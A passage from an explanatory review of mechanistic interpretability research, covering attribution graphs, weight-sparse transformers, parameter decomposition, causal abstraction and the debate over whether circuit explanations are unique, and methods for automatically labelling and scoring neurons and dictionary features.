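The best-known example comes from the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate others that make the names of capitals more likely. Together, these activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both this two-step route and a direct association between the two cities.

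To test this explanation, the researchers intervened on the original model instead of the replacement. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Many kinds of damage might stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the substituted state. The swap is therefore good evidence that the model represents the state and uses it to find the capital. It is weaker evidence that the individual features are the correct units, because the researchers changed whole groups of them at once.

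### Limits of attribution graphs

The error nodes have no interpretation, so the explanation stops wherever an important path runs through one. The attention patterns are also held fixed, so the graph can show that a head moved information from a position but not why the head attended there. In the indirect-object circuit, most of the computation serves to make the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". A graph with fixed attention would show the model copying "Mary", but not how it selected that name. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, write that Kamath and colleagues made some progress on this problem in 2025, but that the resulting attention circuits are usually still not simple.

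Each graph also describes only one prompt. Researchers can calculate connections between features that do not depend on the prompt, but Gao and colleagues note that these are too noisy to give clear circuits. The researchers who produced the Dallas example reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are therefore successes rather than typical graphs.

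Other researchers can now test the method with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool. It calculates attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders, and users can check the results by setting features to new values. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues brought together replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

A replacement model can also produce similar outputs in a different way from the original. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern because a transcoder is wider than the MLP it replaces and may use a different non-linear function. Interventions on the original model, such as the swap, help detect such differences. Two other approaches avoid the problem by finding circuits in the model's own weights.

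### Transformers with few non-zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

They tested these models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well when every node outside it was fixed at its average value. The nodes are individual neurons, or single values that the model reads from or writes to the residual stream, and each edge is one non-zero weight. On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth as large as those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted text equally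 well. Removing a circuit's few nodes from an otherwise intact model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether the model closes quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP has one neuron that is positive at either kind of opening mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so it attends to the opening mark, and the second as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the output. The circuit's four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses 9 of them.

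Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets among 40 tokens give the same average, 0.05, as one among 20.

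The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They also predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list with too many brackets, which it did. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. These predictions are stronger evidence than the circuit's size because they concern inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

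Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They also struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Circuits for harder tasks still contained polysemantic parts. The bracket circuit, for example, has six main channels with 283 connections to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

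Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the type of quotation mark represented in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar edit for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used a small, four-layer dense model, and they call the results preliminary.

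*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports that people can explain the role of a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

### Splitting a trained model's weights into parts

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and divides its weights into simpler pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced its latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition. They write each weight matrix W approximately as a sum of *subcomponents*, so that its effect on an activation h is

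Wh ≈ (v1·h)u1 + (v2·h)u2 + (v3·h)u3 + …

Each subcomponent reads how far the activation extends along one direction v and writes that amount along another direction u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, which allows superposition.

Training looks for subcomponents such that the model needs as few as possible on any one input. Removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the output much. For example, if two subcomponents add 1 and −1 to the same output, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 1, so both count as needed. Training enforces this rule with an adversarial search for the removals that change the output most.

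Without the rule, the method could create a separate subcomponent for every training text and reproduce the model's outputs like a lookup table, without explaining how the model works. The rule also seems to prevent the feature splitting seen in sparse autoencoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew with dictionary size.

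They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use overall, and an average of 205 were needed at each position in the text. Keeping only the needed ones raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after 8–12% of its training, so the decomposition misses much of what the model learned.

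The results also give reason to doubt that an attention head is the right unit. One head in the second layer mostly attends to the previous token, and earlier researchers would have called it a previous token head. But Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents that produces this behaviour across several heads. Ablating the pair's query subcomponent reduced attention to recent tokens in a way that ablating others did not.

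They then built attribution graphs from subcomponents. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A graph with six subcomponents seems to explain this prediction. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. However, this graph came from a search that removed everything else at once. When the researchers also required the graph to withstand adversarial removals, it grew to 150 subcomponents.

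| What happens to the other subcomponents | Probability of "her", 6-part graph | Probability of "her", 150-part graph |
|---|---|---|
| All removed at once | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Partly removed at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed by adversarial search | under 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents can produce "her" by themselves, but the model also uses others to suppress competing words. With everything else removed, the small graph gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which suggests that the graph leaves out parts that work against "her". Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit also left out such parts, called negative name movers. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research on circuits. It could affect the circuits in sparse models, because Gao and colleagues also fixed everything outside a circuit at once, which they acknowledge is an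 imperfect test of faithfulness.

Small graphs can still be informative. Six subcomponents were again enough to predict "his" after "The prince lost". When the researchers used those six on the princess prompt, the model still predicted "his", which suggests that it treats the male pronoun as the default.

Requiring a circuit to pass every adversarial test may be too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues note that an adversarial search can exploit random interference from parts that hardly matter on normal inputs. Their decomposition withstood 20 steps of this search fairly well, but with 320 steps its outputs no longer resembled the original model's. They do not know how much robustness to require, and the size of a circuit depends on that choice.

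Like graphs made from transcoder features, Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs show how strongly one part influenced another on a prompt, but nobody can calculate the model's output from them alone. The researchers therefore consider their explanations incomplete and next aim to describe how the subcomponents interact at the model's non-linear functions.

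## Whether a network has one correct circuit description

Even when a circuit passes demanding tests, other circuits may pass them equally well. To find out whether any do, researchers need an exact standard for when a network carries out an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers a general standard for judging whether a simple algorithm is a faithful description of a network or a "just-so" story.

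### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Their standard relies on an alignment between the algorithm and the network. The alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of network units and a rule for translating that group's activations into a value of the variable. The groups can't overlap, but they don't have to include every unit.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, researchers change some of the network's units, run the network, and translate the resulting activations into the algorithm's variables. In the second, they translate the change into a change to the algorithm's variables, then run the algorithm with that change. Mathematicians draw the procedures as two routes around a square and say the diagram commutes when the results match.

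An abstraction leaves out detail by ignoring units, treating several units as one variable, and treating different values as the same. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the last with a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that crimson caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. A variable that takes the value "red" for both shades is more useful.

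Researchers test an alignment with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the *base*, but replace the activations of one group of units with those from another input, the *source*. They then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

One common test task gives a network four objects. The answer is "yes" if the first two are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. An algorithm for this could compare each pair and then compare the two results. Swapping the result for the first pair has the following effect:

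| Input | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | Yes | No | No |
| Source: D, E, F, F | No | Yes | No |
| Base, with the first comparison from the source | No | No | Yes |

The answer is "no" for both inputs, but the algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap. If the network also changes to "yes", that is good evidence that the chosen units hold the result of the first comparison, because the network could not have copied "yes" from either run.

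Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs of base and source inputs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs. Larger tasks have too many pairs to test, so researchers use a random sample.

### Distributed alignment search

Matching each variable in the algorithm to its own group of whole neurons is often too restrictive. In the hand-built XOR network, for example, AND is h2 and OR is h1 − h2, so both variables need h2. Geiger and colleagues handle such cases by changing the coordinates of the activations before aligning them with the algorithm.

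Distributed alignment search, which Geiger introduced with other colleagues, finds suitable coordinates by training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many coordinates each variable will occupy. They multiply the activations for a base input and a source input by the same orthogonal matrix, which changes the axes but preserves lengths and angles. In the new coordinates, they replace the part of the base activation assigned to one variable with the same part of the source activation. They then convert the result back to the original coordinates and run the rest of the network.

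If the network's answer differs from the algorithm's after the same swap, gradient descent adjusts the matrix to make them agree, while the network's weights stay fixed. After this training, researchers measure the interchange accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

A high score doesn't show that the algorithm is the only one that fits. Both descriptions of the hand-built XOR network, "count minus twice AND" and "OR minus AND", would score perfectly if researchers could use any reversible linear change of coordinates.

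### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

The researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network by itself, with all other units and connections removed. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. For each one, they then looked for ways to read the units as logic gates such as AND and OR. A reading divides each unit's activations into 0 and 1. It is consistent if applying a unit's gate to the values of the units before it always gives the unit's own value. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings.

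They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two logical formulas for XOR and searching for groups of units that matched the formulas' intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each formula. Neither the algorithm nor its location was therefore unique. An appendix gives counts for another XOR network of the same size:

| | Main example | Another XOR network |
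|---|---|---|
| Circuits without errors | 85 | 59 |
| Consistent readings of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tested | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas that align perfectly | 2 | 4 |

There are so many readings partly because researchers can choose where to divide a unit's activations into 0s and 1s. Suppose a unit with two inputs has an activation of 0.1 when neither input is on, 0.3 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. The unit is an OR gate if activations above 0.2 count as 1, and an AND gate if the boundary is 0.5. Each choice affects how later units can be read.

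Some readings also differ only in situations that never arise. One circuit in the appendix has 24 readings, including two that differ only in the output gate. The two gates disagree only when both of the preceding units are 0, and no input to the network produces that combination. An interchange intervention can produce it by taking one unit's value from a different input, and would rule out at least one of the two readings. Many of the 45,543 readings might therefore fail a causal test, whereas the 159 mappings have already passed one.

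Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates and with two to five units in each hidden layer. As the networks grew, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

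Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped after four gates. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which learn many tasks, also have fewer explanations. But the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that transformers trained on language may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects multiple explanations to disappear at scale has to show why.

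### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues examined what happens if the map between network and algorithm can be as complicated as researchers like. Causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and some features, such as the onion-like codes in small recurrent networks, are not linear. They proved that any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network, given five premises:

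- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers for the task.

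The second premise makes the result possible because, if every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input from the activation, compute the values of the algorithm's variables, and write them into separate coordinates. After a swap, the map back to the network can produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and the third premise guarantees that such an activation exists. The map then performs the computation that researchers were trying to attribute to the network.

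The premises are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second premise is almost certain to hold in a transformer with random weights that computes with unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce nearly all outputs in practice. The theorem covers only swaps between values that real inputs produce, which are the swaps researchers normally test.

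Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, because a proof that a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it. They used the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the person giving the object was named first or second at the start of the sentence. With a non-linear map, models with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of almost 100%, although they could not do the task at all. The theorem does not cover these models, because they don't meet its last premise.

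The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly both before and after that point, so its score gave no information about what the model had learned. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability, but it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task itself.

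The choice of map can also change where an algorithm seems to be located. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs of objects, the comparisons were easy to find with linear maps in early layers but much harder to find in the third. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared. One algorithm, which just stores the first object, scored only about 50% with every map. Since a perfect map exists according to the theorem, Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps they tried were not flexible enough.

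The non-linear representation dilemma concerns which maps to allow between a network and an algorithm. If researchers allow any map, they can confirm any algorithm, but if they allow only linear maps, they may miss information that the network stores in another form. Researchers have no agreed way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They had the same problem with flexible probes.

Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. Claims about circuits therefore depend on a claim about representation. A researcher who uses a linear alignment as evidence that a network carries out an algorithm also assumes that the network stores the algorithm's variables in linear subspaces.

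Restricting the map prevents these trivial matches, but it does not make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues used a tighter restriction than linearity, assigning variables only to whole units, and still found 159 perfect mappings.

Testing a map on new kinds of input helps more. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. It had learned facts about particular names instead of a general procedure. This test can reveal that a map works like a lookup table, but it may not distinguish between two algorithms that both generalise.

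### Every subset of twelve neurons

Although nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, researchers can test every part of a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this after a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. In the demonstration, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain, but answered "Simba", the hero, when Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 with the group removed, compared with 0.91 with 18 random neurons removed from the same layers.

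Yavuz accepts that the group matters, but asks how much of it the model needs and whether other neurons would do as well. He studied three much smaller models with questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the neurons' values with those from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). He counted an answer as flipped if the model gave Simba, or the equivalent in another question, a higher score than the correct answer.

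| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flipped by each of two subsets with no neuron in common | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Smallest subset that flipped the *Lion King* answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |

Flipping an answer rarely required the full group of neurons, and for some questions a single neuron was enough. When two separate subsets can each flip an answer, testing one of them does not show that only its neurons can do so.

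These subsets may not be rival explanations in the sense Méloux and colleagues meant. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects were mostly additive. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 points and each of six neurons can reduce that lead by 0.8. Any three neurons can flip the answer, so the six form two separate groups that can each do it. If the lead is 3 points, flipping the answer takes four neurons, and six neurons can't form two separate groups of four. The number of separate groups depends on the size of the lead, even though each neuron's effect is the same in both cases.

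The results fit this pattern. Separate subsets flipped the answer in 13 of 15 cases where the model's lead was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases where it was 4 or more. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because he chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

Yavuz also found a group of neurons that passed the usual checks but apparently carried no information about the question. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to choose a country's capital from two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and ten new ones. But when he replaced the neurons' values with values from questions about other capitals, the lead hardly changed, because the neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the country was. Setting them to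 zero had removed a constant signal that the model relied on.

This is the clearest practical lesson of the study, because a comparison with random neurons would not have revealed the problem. The groups for the two-step questions did better, affecting other questions much less than their own. However, copying in values from an unrelated two-step question also disrupted the correct answer considerably, so part of the original effect did not depend on Simba.

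Yavuz's single-author study is small, with at most 11 two-step questions per model, and he changed neurons only at the last token of the prompt. He did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and he identified the separate subsets from scores without checking what the model would write. He also cites larger-scale evidence from *All circuits lead to Rome* (2026), which reports several structurally different circuits for the same task in a large language model, all faithful and sparse.

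### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Scientists often accept several explanations of the same thing, a position philosophers call explanatory pluralism. A biologist and a chemist, for example, can describe one cell differently because they have different questions or work at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues agree with pluralism in general, but it does not fully account for their results because they deliberately fixed both the question and the level of detail. Classical mechanics is a closer comparison. Its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

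Another response is to judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues point to a dispute over distributed alignment search. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that its interventions can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, and so misrepresent how the network works. Part of Wu and colleagues' reply was that people can still use the resulting explanations to predict and control the network. This defence is reasonable if the goal is to steer a model on familiar inputs, but weaker if the goal is to know what the model will do in new situations, because explanations that give the same predictions on every tested input can give different predictions on others.

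Researchers could instead tighten the criteria. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They see more promise in applying causal abstraction in full, which would require researchers to account for all of the network's states and causally justify everything they leave out. They also recommend testing each explanation against several independent criteria.

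In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying what it is, so they don't have to choose between explanations. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. On this view, a network may have a class of equivalent interpretations, and the differences between them don't matter.

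One test of whether two networks share an interpretation uses variants of each network, made by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. It measures how often a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. This should happen nearly always if the two networks have different interpretations, which gives a score, called congruity, of 0. It should happen about half the time if they share an interpretation, which gives a congruity of 1.

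Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the indirect-object task, earlier researchers had found one circuit in two GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected.

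If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a larger one. They would still need circuits, because Sun and Toneva used known circuits to decide which parts of the language models they could safely change. The method also measures similarity by how well a linear map converts one network's activations into the other's, so it relies on the same kind of assumption as a linear alignment.

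Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network contains a definite explanation for researchers to find. According to their Explanatory View Hypothesis, a network that generalises to new data has learned some of the structure in its training data, and its internal computation contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour. They call the ideal version of this explanation the *ur-explanation*. A researcher's account is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, whereas behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs.

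This view gives a reason to reject the alignments with untrained models. Those models have learned nothing, so any algorithm found in them must come from the map. It is less helpful for choosing among the 159 mappings, which already match the XOR network's intermediate steps under interventions. Comparing an algorithm's steps with activations also requires a map between them, and the definition does not specify which maps are allowed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state in a footnote that the ur-explanation is unique, but the published paper does not include the argument the footnote refers to.

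They also accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it. People start with different concepts, and someone who has to guarantee that a model is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. Every method also makes assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that features are sparse and linear. Researchers with different aims could therefore describe a network differently even if it has only one ur-explanation.

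## Words attached to single neurons and features

A causal alignment requires researchers to know in advance what each variable of an algorithm means. Most units inside a language model, whether neurons or dictionary features, have no name. Researchers can start from a word and look for its counterpart in the network, or start from a unit and look for words that fit it.

### From a word to its counterpart

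Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, matched units in image networks to a fixed list of concepts. The researchers took pictures in which people had outlined things such as dogs and wheels, marked the areas where each unit responded most strongly, and compared those areas with the outlines. A unit's score for a concept is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one. If a unit responds strongly to 100 pixels, a dog covers 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score for "dog" is 50/200 = 0.25. The researchers named each unit after its best-scoring concept if the score was high enough.

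Kim and colleagues (2018) match a concept to a direction instead of a unit. To test whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, researchers collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, then train a linear probe to distinguish the classifier's activations on the two sets. The probe's direction is called the concept activation vector. For each zebra picture, they calculate whether a small step in that direction raises the score for "zebra". If it does so for 80 of 100 pictures, the result is 0.8. They compare this result with those for directions trained on random pictures alone, because an arbitrary direction can also raise the score.

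Both methods define a concept by examples, so it is fairly clear what "striped" means in a given study. However, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that a fixed list may leave out concepts the model has learned but the researchers did not think of.

### From a unit to a label

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) started with single neurons and looked for words to describe them. They showed GPT-4 texts that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 proposed a short label. In a test called simulation, a model then predicted the neuron's activations on other texts using only the label. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

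Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 10 and 4, and the predictions are 0, 2, 8 and 2. Subtracting the averages, 3.5 and 3, gives

true: −3.5, −3.5, 6.5, 0.5

predicted: −3, −1, 5, −1

Multiplying these pair by pair and adding the products gives 46. The squares add up to 67 and 36, so the correlation is 46/√(67 × 36) ≈ 0.94. Halving every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, so the score measures whether the activations rise and fall as predicted, but not whether the predictions are the right size.

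Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, though its scores improved when it looked for counterexamples and revised its labels.

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers far more units to test, so they needed tests that used less compute. In 2024 Paulo and colleagues introduced two that require only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model reads the label and a passage and judges whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the label. A common score for both is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on the others, so guessing scores 0.5. *Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder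 features* proposes using these tests for a first survey of a model's features and following up with methods that use more compute.

People can also use the labels to predict when units will activate. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical text retrieval, five medical experts read labels and judged whether particular passages would activate the units. Their averaged judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages. The researchers had drawn the units from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result is weak evidence about typical labels.

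### Labels fitted to the strongest activations

The texts that activate a unit most strongly often share an obvious theme, but they are a small part of what the unit responds to. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne studied features of Gemma 2 2B and reported that weaker activations make up over 98% of the total and look much noisier. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) still writes each label from at most five top examples. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead samples documents from every level of activation, including zero, then tests the label by having a model predict which level each of 50 documents came from.

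Yes-or-no tests of whether a feature is active can't detect a label that is wrong only about how strongly the feature activates. Zhang and Wang showed this with 80 artificial features. For each one, they compared the correct label with one that swapped the cases of strong and medium activation, so both labels agreed on when the feature was active. Yes-or-no scoring ranked the correct label higher for at most 22 features, while scoring based on predicting the size of each activation did so for 67. In Zhang and Wang's own test, a model uses the label to put three passages, with low, medium and high activation, in order. This test ranked the correct label higher for all 80 features.

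On real autoencoders, the model found the exact order about 62% of the time for the features that contributed most to the total activation, and 64% of the time for the rest. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time, so the labels carry some information about strength.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of GPT-4's best labels, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and on nothing else. Only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of those that activated the neuron fitted the label. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday but active on one about Philadelphia. Among these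 labels, simulation score and accuracy were barely correlated (−0.1), though all the scores lay in a narrow range.

A wrong label can score so well because of how the test texts are chosen. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", and if one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the random five does is about 0.5%. The label will therefore almost always score perfectly, although it is wrong about half of what it covers.

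Some labels are too vague to test. Over 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", a label that might or might not cover pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. This would remove the ambiguity, but for most of the things people have words for, it would be hard to write a program that recognises them.

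Parkhamchuk and Payne found similar problems with newer labels. They checked 50 labels from Delphi, a widely used open-source tool, and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature was about the next token, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long. They then asked interpretability researchers to write careful labels for 27 features, with labels that covered edge cases and effects on the output. In the detection test, the researchers' labels averaged 58%, compared with 85% for Delphi's.

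In one case, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, while the researchers' label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the longer labels were more accurate but harder for the scoring model to apply. That is plausible, since most activating passages would contain "so far", but Parkhamchuk and Payne judged accuracy by their own criteria. They also used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the scorer, and a stronger one might apply qualified labels better.

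### When a unit is active and what it does

Even an accurate description of a unit's inputs can leave out its function. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely to come next, or it might add one to a count of sentences.

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether neurons function as their labels describe. If a neuron represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing its value with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran such tests on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. They swapped the values of single neurons and of groups, starting with the neurons whose labels most clearly matched the concept. On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than random ones. The results were somewhat better for neurons with labels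 about numbers.

The researchers also chose neurons by measuring how closely their activations tracked the relevant words. Swapping these neurons had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Since this method also uses only information about when neurons are active, part of the failure must come from inaccurate labels. The rest may come from using single neurons as the unit, because Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as its label predicted.

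Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wrote labels from a unit's effects instead. They used two methods:

- Vocabulary projection multiplies the direction that the unit writes by the model's final matrix. This gives a score for every token, and a language model summarises the 50 highest and 50 lowest.
- Token change holds the unit at a high value on 32 random prompts. A language model summarises the tokens whose scores change most.

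The researchers compared these output-based labels with ordinary input-based ones in two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. In the output test, they amplified the unit, and separately two random units, while the model continued openings such as "I think". A judge then tried to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

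| Label for neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Labels that passed the input test |
|---|---|
| From the strongest inputs | 85.6% |
| Best of several input-based labels | 89.8% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% |
| Token change | 74% |

A label unrelated to the neuron should pass this test about half the time, so the output-based labels contain some information about inputs, but much less than the input-based labels. In the output test, the output-based labels generally did better. The gap between the two kinds of label reached 15 to 30 percentage points in some comparisons. Labels that combined both sources usually did best, and for Gemma 2 they improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 points in each test.

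Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 features that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the labels were similar, and in 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label. In another 23% the labels described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature was active on sentences about business competition and promoted words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In the remaining 13% the labels had no clear relation. They also cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several input-based scores correlated negatively with a score based on interventions.

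Output-based labels can also help researchers find inputs they have missed. Some dictionary features are "dead", meaning that they are never active on the texts in a collection, so researchers have no examples from which to write an input-based label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new prompts for Gemma 2 2B from the tokens that such features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features they sampled from the residual stream and 9% of those from MLPs. But the method relies on the model's vocabulary, so it may not work for features that can't be described by a token, such as a position in the text.

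### Good scores that say little about the label

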